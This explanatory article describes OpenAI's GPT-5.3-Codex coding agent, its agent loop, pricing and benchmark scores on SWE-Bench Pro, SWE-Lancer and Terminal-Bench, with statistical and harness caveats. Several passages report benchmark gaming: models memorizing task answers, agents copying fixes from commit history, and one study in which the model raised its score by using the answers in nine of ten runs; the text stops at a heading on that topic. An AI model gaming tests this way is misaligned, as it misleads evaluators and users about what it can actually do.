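# GPT-5.3-Codex: capabilities, benchmark results and agentic coding features

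## What GPT-5.3-Codex is and how a coding agent works

GPT-5.3-Codex is a large language model that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026. OpenAI built it for coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task finished. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the model brings together GPT-5.2-Codex's skill at coding and GPT-5.2's general reasoning and knowledge of professional work, and runs 25% faster. OpenAI also promoted it for work outside programming, such as making slide decks, analysing spreadsheets and operating a desktop computer. OpenAI does not intend it for conversation, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

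GPT-5.3-Codex is a model that runs in Codex, a product OpenAI launched in April 2025 as a command-line program. By February 2026 people could also use Codex through a desktop app, an extension for code editors and a website. These all share what *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) calls the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, passes on its commands and returns the results. Other models have run in the same harness, and GPT-5.3-Codex has also run in other companies' products. OpenAI had already used the name Codex in 2021 for a descendant of GPT-3 that powered the first version of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. That model suggested lines and functions as a programmer typed, but it could not run the code it wrote.

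### One bug fix, step by step

A language model takes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and produces more tokens one at a time. It cannot open a file on its own, so the harness turns some of its output into actions. Suppose a developer opens Codex in the folder of an online shop and types that the cart total is too low. The bug is invented, but the mechanism follows the description by Bolin, a member of OpenAI's technical staff.

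The harness adds other material to the request before sending it to the model. The full input, called the prompt, includes general instructions and a list of tools for running shell commands, keeping a plan and searching the web, along with any tools the user has added. It then describes the sandbox, the restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Any standing instructions from the user and the name of the current folder come next, and the sentence about the cart goes last. Each item has a rank, and instructions from OpenAI's servers outrank those from the user.

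The model produces some reasoning tokens and then, instead of an answer, a request to search the project for `cart_total`. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The search finds a file, so the model requests its contents, which include a loop over `range(len(items) - 1)` that skips the last item in the cart. The third request is an edit that deletes the `- 1`, and the fourth runs the shop's tests. Thirteen pass and one fails, because whoever wrote the failing test copied its expected total from the faulty code.

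At this point the model could make every test pass by putting the bug back. Instead, it corrects the test, runs the suite again, gets fourteen passes and writes the developer a short note on what it changed. The note contains no tool request, so the loop ends. The fix took six tool calls and seven calls to the model.

Bolin calls everything from the request to the closing message a turn. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and the closing message may be a question to the user. The basic loop has no independent check of the work, so the agent stops when the model stops calling tools, even if the bug remains.

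### Context, cost and effort

Codex sends the whole conversation history with every call instead of relying on OpenAI's servers to store it, which makes it easier to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. The prompt grows as the history does, but it must fit within the model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. According to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's window is 400,000 tokens, which is roughly 300,000 English words. Output counts toward this limit, so a reply of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens, leaves 272,000 for everything before it. When a session gets too long, Codex replaces its earlier part with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

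Caching makes it much less expensive to resend the whole conversation with each call to the model. Suppose a task starts with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and needs twenty calls, with the conversation growing by 1,000 tokens between calls. The last prompt is 29,000 tokens long, and the twenty prompts total 390,000 tokens. Without caching, that input would cost 68 cents at GPT-5.3-Codex's list price of $1.75 per million input tokens. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as a previous one, OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier computation, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for the repeated part. If the cache catches every repeat, the input costs about 11 cents.

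This is why Codex adds a message at the end of the conversation, and leaves the earlier messages unchanged, when a user moves to another folder mid-session. Bolin reports that an early version listed some external tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to prevent a match.

Users can also set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting, to low, medium, high or xhigh. Higher effort generally uses more tokens, so it takes longer and costs more. OpenAI ran all the evaluations in its launch announcement at xhigh, so those scores are for the model's most expensive setting.

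### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. In a coding benchmark, the graders typically give the agent a real project as it stood before some change, along with a description of what needs doing. After the loop has run, they apply tests that the agent has not seen, which provide the outside check that the loop lacks. The score depends on the model, the harness and the reasoning effort together, so the same model can score differently in another harness.

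The number of attempts matters as well. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A task that the model solves 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@12 of nearly 99%. Over a whole benchmark the gap is usually smaller, because the model solves some tasks every time and others never. In its security tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used pass@12 for a set of hacking puzzles and pass@1 for flaws in web applications, where it wanted to know how consistent the model was. For a developer with a bug to fix, pass@1 is usually the more relevant figure, because twelve attempts help only if there is a way to identify a successful one.

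### Where the model came from

The first model in OpenAI's current Codex line, codex-1, came out in May 2025 and was a version of its o3 reasoning model. GPT-5-Codex followed in September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* describes the training of GPT-5-Codex as reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. One aim was for the model to keep running tests until they passed. OpenAI thus trains for the behaviour in the cart example, and the harness only makes it possible.

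From then on, OpenAI maintained two lines of models, one general and one for coding. The table lists the main steps. Most of its dates for the API, which lets outside developers call a model from their own software, come from OpenAI's *Changelog*.

| Model | Release | In the API | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 | General model |
| GPT-5-Codex | Sep 15, 2025 | Sep 23, 2025 | Coding version of GPT-5 |
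| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 19, 2025 | Dec 4, 2025 | Coding model on an updated reasoning model |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | Dec 11, 2025 | General model |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Dec 18, 2025 | Jan 14, 2026 | Coding version of GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | Feb 24, 2026 | Coding model with GPT-5.2's general knowledge |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | Mar 5, 2026 | General model with GPT-5.3-Codex's coding ability |

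OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the first model OpenAI trained to work across several context windows through compaction. The model's successors kept the technique.

OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex brings together GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2, which were already closely related. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2-Codex was a version of GPT-5.2 tuned for coding agents. Users had to choose between the coding model and the general one, and GPT-5.3-Codex was meant to remove that choice. OpenAI's phrase "together in one model" is best read as a claim about results. To support it, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on coding benchmarks and matched GPT-5.2 on a test of office work. It published no office-work score for GPT-5.2-Codex, so the comparison doesn't show how much general ability that model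 lacked.

OpenAI has not explained how it joined them. It might have trained GPT-5.2-Codex further on general work, started again from a newer base model, or combined the two sets of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some new training certainly took place, since the launch announcement mentions a training run for the release, and the system card describes reinforcement learning in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked. OpenAI also wrote that this was the first model it had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. It did not give the model's size or describe the training data, but it did disclose the hardware, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 systems, and the model's knowledge cutoff, August 31, 2025.

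OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or training data. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex came from a larger model or from better training, and they cannot check directly whether the data included a benchmark's tasks or their solutions.

The two lines did not stay separate much longer. A month later, OpenAI described GPT-5.4 as its first mainline reasoning model with the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, and said the new version number was partly meant to simplify the choice of models in Codex.

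### Release, price and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that its rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, reported that the two launches were minutes apart. heise's *GPT-5.3-Codex* noted that OpenAI had released the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, less than two months earlier.

People with paid ChatGPT plans got the model first, in all versions of Codex. OpenAI said only that it was working to enable API access safely and soon, and that access came 19 days later. The delay looks normal for OpenAI, since the earlier Codex models in the table reached the API after 8 to 27 days. Caution may also have played a part, because this was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, the level at which its policy requires extra safeguards.

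In the API, the model takes text and images and returns text. Output costs $14 per million tokens, eight times as much as input, and both prices are the same as for GPT-5.2. A week after the launch, OpenAI added GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a faster variant that runs on specialised Cerebras chips. OpenAI first released it as a text-only research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers. Results for one model may not hold for the other.

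GPT-5.3-Codex disappeared from Codex on June 2, 2026, less than four months after its release, according to a user's complaint in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Three days later, GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) recommended the model to Copilot users as the replacement for GPT-5.2-Codex.

As of December 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex is still available in the API, but it is several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI offers the public. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut GPT-5.3-Codex down on April 1, 2027. This gives developers six months' notice, while OpenAI's policy for Codex variants promises at least three. The recommended replacement is GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI's *Changelog* lists at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

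## Coding benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-Lancer and Terminal-Bench 2.0

At launch, OpenAI reported scores for GPT-5.3-Codex on three coding benchmarks and called those on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0 industry highs. All the scores below are OpenAI's own, measured at xhigh reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (Public) | 56.8% | 56.4% | 55.6% |
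| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | 81.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77.3% | 64.0% | 62.2% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scores 0.4 points higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, 5.4 higher on SWE-Lancer and 13.3 higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The SWE-Bench Pro gain is too small to count as an improvement. The Terminal-Bench gain is probably real, although GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 64% and 78% on the same tasks in other people's runs, depending mostly on the harness.

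### Why OpenAI moved to SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro follows the design of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose tasks come from resolved bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. Some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in model announcements.

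By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. In the launch announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex, it briefly explained that SWE-bench Verified covers only Python, while SWE-Bench Pro covers four languages, is harder and is more resistant to contamination, which happens when a model sees a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published 18 days later, gives a fuller explanation. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks. In one, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so an agent that fixes the problem but calls its function something else fails.

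OpenAI also found more damaging evidence of contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the tasks, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter that the description left out, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. Unfair tests therefore give models that have seen the answers an advantage over models that are only good at programming.

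OpenAI ran the same checks on SWE-Bench Pro and also found contamination, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to the benchmark.

### What a SWE-Bench Pro task contains

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, split into three sets. OpenAI's scores are for the public set, which has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Scale keeps another 858 tasks hidden so it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from private code that Scale bought from startups.

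Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes from two consecutive versions of a project, the second of which fixes a bug or adds a feature. The agent starts from the earlier version. The researchers grade its work with the tests added in the later version and use the programmers' other changes as a reference solution. They excluded tasks that needed only small edits. The average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines.

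One task comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to give every published book a web page. The agent must add Google Books as a fallback for details of new books, because the software's main sources, Amazon and ISBNdb, sometimes have nothing useful. The agent receives the code, a list of requirements and a problem statement that explains why the change is needed. One requirement is that if Google returns more than one match for a book, the software must log a warning and skip the book. Where the tests call new functions or classes, the agent also gets a list of their names and inputs.

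The graders then run two groups of tests, and the agent gets credit only if all of them pass. The first group failed on the old code, so passing now shows that the new feature works. The second group passed on the old code, so passing again shows that the agent has not broken anything those tests cover.

SWE-Bench Pro's requirements are unusually detailed because each project's own tests were written for one programmer's solution, and other good solutions may fail them. When Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the problem statement, its score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The detail makes the grading fairer, but it also makes the benchmark mostly a test of how well a model carries out a precise specification, rather than how well it handles the vague one-sentence requests that developers may type into Codex.

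To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They reasoned that AI companies would have legal grounds to keep such code out of their training data. The licences only deter companies from training on the code, which is still on public websites. GPT-5 at high effort scored 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the startups' code. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of company software, but contamination of the public set would produce the same pattern.

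### A gain of three tasks

Of the 731 public tasks, 56.8% is 415 and 56.4% is 412, so GPT-5.3-Codex solved about three more than GPT-5.2-Codex. A score on a limited set of tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. The usual measure of its uncertainty is the standard error,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.568 and n = 731, it comes to 1.8 percentage points. An estimate falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time, which gives the 56.8% a margin of 3.6 points either way. The uncertainty of a difference between two scores is larger. If the errors are independent, it is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.6 points, for a margin of about 5. The gain was 0.4.

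This calculation is too pessimistic, because both models attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard selection would have hurt both. It is better to count only the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. In the most favourable case, GPT-5.3-Codex solved everything that GPT-5.2-Codex solved and three tasks more. Even then, if two equally good models differed on three tasks, one of them would solve all three one time in four. Models usually differ on many more tasks, with gains and losses that mostly cancel, which makes a net gain of three even weaker evidence of improvement.

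GPT-5.2 is also within the margin, as is GPT-5.4, for which OpenAI reported 57.7% a month later. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex needed fewer tokens than any earlier model could be true even if the model did not solve more tasks.

### Broken tasks and copied answers

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro a few months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents built on Codex examined each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken. Nobody reviewed the remaining tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher.

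Some tests require details that the agent can't know, and some task descriptions point to the wrong behaviour. In another Open Library task, the description specifies one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Other tests are too weak and pass incomplete work. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

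If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 415 tasks in all, so it solved between 38% of the sound tasks, if it also passed every broken one, and 81%, if it passed no broken ones. OpenAI's totals don't narrow this range.

Later scores show that models do pass broken tasks. OpenAI notes that the best result on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a model that failed every broken task could not get much above 70%. (Part of that rise came from spending more. The 23.3% matches Scale's figure for GPT-5 at medium effort with a limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with the limit and 41.8% without it.)

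Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because models had copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of its past changes, as The Decoder also reported. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organisation, had found the same problem. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that an agent that can run shell commands could search the history for the later fix or download the corrected code from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own tests, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the solutions. OpenAI did not say in its launch announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex whether it had taken similar precautions.

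### Outside runs of SWE-Bench Pro

CAIS also wanted to test every model in the same harness, so it chose Terminus 2, which gives a model a single tool: a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. For OpenAI's models, CAIS compared the results with runs in Codex.

| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS, Codex | CAIS, Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
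| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |

The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.3-Codex. The closest model in it is GPT-5.4. Using OpenAI's harness, CAIS came within 3 points of OpenAI's figure for that model, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. In Terminus 2, GPT-5.4 scored another 4 points lower, and the two smaller models scored 12 and 15 points lower. GPT-5.4 is 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the companies' own figures but 6 points behind it in Terminus 2.

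Scale runs its own standardised tests, and Morph, a vendor of coding tools, copied the results in September 2026. The 14 models in that list do not include GPT-5.3-Codex either. Its two predecessors scored much lower than in OpenAI's runs. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 41.0% on the public set instead of 56.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 29.9% instead of 55.6%. The coding version therefore led the general one by about 11 points in Scale's tests, but by less than one point in OpenAI's. A standardised run of GPT-5.3-Codex might also have shown a difference from GPT-5.2-Codex that OpenAI's setup hides, but neither Scale's list nor CAIS's comparison includes one, so the 56.8% depends on OpenAI's own test.

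### SWE-Lancer: freelance jobs

*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI researchers built from more than 1,400 software jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The jobs were worth $1 million in total and range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In some tasks the model writes the code, and in others it acts as the manager and chooses between competing proposals, which graders check against the real manager's choice. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4% on the coding tasks, which OpenAI labels IC for "individual contributor", in the public part of the benchmark, called Diamond.

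SWE-Lancer grades solutions with end-to-end tests, which operate the finished application as a customer would. In a hypothetical job, a client offers $500 to fix an expenses app that sometimes counts a receipt twice. The agent gets the client's description and the app's code. After the agent finishes, the test starts the app, uploads a receipt, submits the claim and checks the total on the screen. The agent can name its functions as it likes or fix the fault in an unexpected place, so a good solution is less likely to fail than in SWE-Bench Pro. But a fix can pass even if it breaks a part of the app that the test doesn't cover. Experienced engineers checked each test three times.

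Running a whole application is also less predictable than running a few tests on its code. The original tasks needed an internet connection, which was a major cause of inconsistent scores. OpenAI removed that requirement in July 2025, so earlier scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned just over 40% of the $1 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks*. That figure is a share of the money and includes the management tasks. OpenAI did not specify in the launch announcement whether GPT-5.3-Codex's 81.4% is a share of the money or of the tasks.

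OpenAI did not give the number of tasks either. If the two scores are independent, a gain from 76.0% to 81.4% exceeds the 95% margin of error only if the benchmark has at least about 440 tasks. A task-by-task comparison might be more favourable, but OpenAI published only totals. The tasks had also been public for six months by the model's knowledge cutoff in late August 2025, so contamination is possible here as well. The 5.4-point gain is moderate evidence of an improvement, and OpenAI measured it on its own benchmark.

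### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench tests how well an agent completes tasks by typing commands. Stanford University and the Laude Institute lead the project, and nearly 100 developers have contributed to it. Version 2.0 came out in November 2025 with 89 tasks, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page by Snorkel AI, one of the contributors. Software engineering accounts for 26 of the tasks, and the others include system administration, security, data science and scientific computing. The contributors rated 30 of the 89 tasks as hard.

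Each task has a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The container is an isolated copy of a computer system with the necessary files and programs already in it. The agent receives the instruction and works in the container until it finishes or runs out of time. Graders then run the tests on the container's final state, regardless of how the agent reached it. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

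Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models, describes an example task on its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* results page. The agent must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews with the fastText tool. The model must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach at least 62% accuracy on reviews the agent has not seen. These requirements conflict because larger models are usually more accurate. Training also takes time that the agent might need for a second try.

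At the end of February 2026, the developer Simon Willison loaded the public leaderboard's raw results into a database (simonw, 2026, *Terminal Bench 2.0*). Agents had passed the fastText task in 12 of 123 attempts and run out of time in 83. All 123 attempts failed on another task, compiling the video game Doom for an unusual type of processor.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of these failures. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine depended on outside software or data that had since changed, and eight did not allow enough time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others the instructions did not match the tests. For example, one task specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, gained 12.1% from the repairs, the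 most of any model and harness combination the team compared.

Faulty tasks lower the scores of old and new models alike, so they do not explain why GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex, but chance might. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the gain of 13.3 points is about twelve tasks. The standard errors of the two scores are 4.4 and 5.1 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 13.2 points, which the gain barely exceeds. A task-by-task comparison would probably give stronger evidence of a real improvement. For example, if GPT-5.3-Codex solved sixteen tasks that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, and failed four that GPT-5.2-Codex solved, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

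OpenAI also seems to have averaged several runs, because no whole number of tasks out of 89 gives 77.3%. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, which can be considerable. In five runs of GPT-5.3-Codex in a harness called CodeBrain-1, the number of solved tasks varied from 60 to 66. Averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

The best evidence for the improvement is that Vals AI found a similar one. It ran the models in Terminus 2 and got 64.05% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.69% for GPT-5.2, a difference of 11 tasks. OpenAI's figures for the same two models differ by about 13 tasks. Vals AI did not list GPT-5.2-Codex, but OpenAI had reported a score for it less than two percentage points above GPT-5.2's.

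### How much the harness matters

OpenAI's 77.3% and Vals AI's 64.05% are scores for the same model on the same benchmark, but OpenAI ran the model in Codex, while Vals AI used Terminus 2. The public leaderboard shows similar differences because anyone can submit results for a combination of model and harness. Most submissions contain five attempts at each task, for a total of 445 attempts. The percentages below are passes out of 445 attempts, calculated from the raw results that simonw collected.

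| Harness | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 64.7% | 62.9% |
| Mux | 68.5% | 66.5% |
| CodeBrain-1 | 70.3% | – |
| Judy | – | 71.9% |
| Terminus-KIRA | – | 74.4% |
| Simple Codex | 74.6% | – |
| Droid | 77.3% | 69.9% |

Changing the harness raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 12.6 points, almost as much as the gain OpenAI reported from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 65.8% of its attempts in a harness called Deep Agents, slightly more than GPT-5.3-Codex passed in Terminus 2.

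Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a later copy of the official leaderboard, lists GPT-5.3-Codex in six harnesses other than Terminus 2, with scores ranging from 69.1% to 78.4% (SageAgent). Mux scores 74.6% there, about 6 points higher than in the raw results from February, so its developers may have submitted a better run.

Time limits alone do not explain why GPT-5.3-Codex's results differ between harnesses. The model ran over the limit in 92 of its 445 attempts in Terminus 2 and 90 times in Simple Codex, yet it passed 288 attempts in Terminus 2 and 332 in Simple Codex. It ran over only 29 times in Droid and as few in Mux, but passed far fewer attempts in Mux. The research group Epoch AI points out that some harnesses set or change a model's reasoning effort in ways that evaluators cannot see or correct. Developers can also tune a harness to the benchmark's 89 public tasks, which would raise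 its leaderboard rank without helping its users as much.

The problem persisted with newer models and the repaired tasks. For GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI reports 88.0% and Anthropic reports about 81%, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). In the Terminal-Bench team's own tests, the model scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2.

### Comparison with Claude Opus 4.6

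OpenAI reported 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic reported 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day. *Opus 4.6 vs GPT Codex 5.3 vs GPT 5.4* warns that the two scores are not directly comparable because Anthropic used Terminus 2 and OpenAI used Codex to run the benchmark.

When both models use Terminus 2, the leaderboard lists GPT-5.3-Codex at about 65% (288 of 445 attempts passed) and Opus 4.6 at about 63% (280 of 445). The difference is eight attempts, or fewer than two tasks per run. Vals AI, also using Terminus 2, found a larger gap of 64.05% to 58.43%, which is five tasks. In Mux, the gap was nine attempts. None of these gaps is decisive alone, but all favour GPT-5.3-Codex. A lead of 2 to 6 points in a shared harness is a fairer estimate than 12 points.

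Droid's gap of more than 7 points is less reliable because the company behind it may have improved the harness between runs. The company ran Opus 4.6 at the end of January, before the model's public release, and GPT-5.3-Codex in the second half of February.

It is less clear which model scores higher when each runs in its best harness. Codesota's copy of the leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 at 79.8% in ForgeCode, above GPT-5.3-Codex's best of 78.4%. A later copy by Snorkel AI has no ForgeCode entry in its top ten, although 79.8% would have been high enough, so the leaderboard's maintainers may have removed that result. The next best result for Opus 4.6 is 75.3%, which is below GPT-5.3-Codex's best.

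The two models' strengths also seem to differ. GPT-5.3-Codex in Droid solved the `regex-chess` task in all five attempts, while Opus 4.6 in Judy never did. The results were reversed on `qemu-alpine-ssh`, which involves a virtual machine. simonw concludes that the models have "genuinely different capability profiles". But the models ran in different harnesses, so some of the contrast could be due to differences between Droid and Judy.

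On SWE-Bench Pro, the developers report 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 53.4% for Opus 4.6, a difference within the margin of error. CAIS measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6 in Terminus 2, only 0.1 points below GPT-5.3-Codex's reported score. These results do not show that either model was better at changing existing software.

### The best scores now

GPT-5.3-Codex outscored its successor, GPT-5.4, on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%, 2 points lower, and Vals AI found a wider gap. GPT-5.5 later passed both models. The highest entry in Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard is 84.7%, for GPT-5.5 in a harness called NexAU-AHE.

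Most of the room for improvement on these tasks has since gone. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 87.64% as of October 1, 2026, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 87.27%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. It tested GPT-6 Astra in the Terminus 2 harness. Snorkel AI reports 87.4% for the same model in Codex, so the choice of harness made almost no difference for this model.

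The Terminal-Bench team released version 3.0, a set of 74 harder tasks, because the top models' scores had become too close together. The best models scored about 34% on it at release. On version 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 64.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 58.2%.

SWE-Bench Pro scores depend on who runs the test. The highest score OpenAI cited in its audit was 80.3%, while the highest public-set score in Scale's standardised results in September 2026 was 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI has not named a successor to the benchmark, but it has asked for new ones that experienced developers write specifically to test models, rather than ones that take tasks from the history of existing projects.

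## Outside studies of the model's coding work

The launch benchmarks give an agent one task and grade the result with hidden tests. Programmers also keep tests up to date, upgrade software from one release to the next and extend code they wrote earlier. In 2026, researchers outside OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on these other kinds of work. It scored at or near the top of most comparisons but often missed problems that no failing test revealed. In one study, it raised its own score by using the answers in nine out of ten runs.

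### Updating tests after a code change

When a project's code changes, some of its tests need to change too. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, collected 314 such changes from ten open-source Java projects. In each task, the agent receives the project with the new code and the old tests. It has to find and update the tests that need work, and the researchers compare its edits with the ones the project's developers made.

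One task comes from jsoup, a library for reading HTML. Its developers changed how it indents some elements, and three tests failed because they were written for the old layout. The researchers call these breaking tests. Another test, `unwrap`, removes line breaks before it compares two pieces of HTML. It still passed but could not detect a mistake in the new layout, which makes it stale. The developers also wrote a new test for the layout, which the researchers count as missing from the old set.

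GPT-5.3-Codex, running in the Codex CLI, fixed all three failing tests. It found two of them only when it ran the full test suite, because they were in a different part of the project. It also wrote a new test, which covered one of the three cases in the developers' version. It did not change `unwrap`.

The model had the same weakness across the whole benchmark. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the agent's edits that match the developers') and recall (the share of the developers' edits that the agent found):

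F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Harness and model | All | Breaking | Stale | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 49.4% | 60.3% | 37.4% | 54.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 49.3% | 60.6% | 37.1% | 53.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.1% | 59.6% | 35.0% | 54.1% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.7% | 58.6% | 33.4% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.3-Codex came first, 0.1 points ahead of GLM-5, an open-weight model. Three other combinations scored between 48% and 49% overall, so the results are no reason to prefer one of these models for this task.

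GPT-5.3-Codex found 69% of the breaking tests but only 44% of the stale ones. A simple program that flags every test calling the changed code found 59% of the stale tests, although only 2% of its flags were correct. An agent that looked for stale tests could therefore have found many of them. Shang and colleagues found that agents ran the tests, fixed what failed and ran them again, a process that doesn't reveal stale tests because they never fail. The researchers' instructions probably contributed, because they allowed an agent to stop once the tests passed and covered the changed code. The grading is also strict, since an agent loses points for improving a test that the developers left unchanged.

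The model's edits nearly always ran, and they had the highest combined quality score, 72.3% against 70.5% for Claude Code. That lead is weak evidence of better edits, because Claude Code scored higher on two of the three components. Those two measure how much the code run by the agent's tests overlaps with the code run by the developers' tests, and how closely the agent's edits resemble the developers' edits.

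### Raising a score without solving the task

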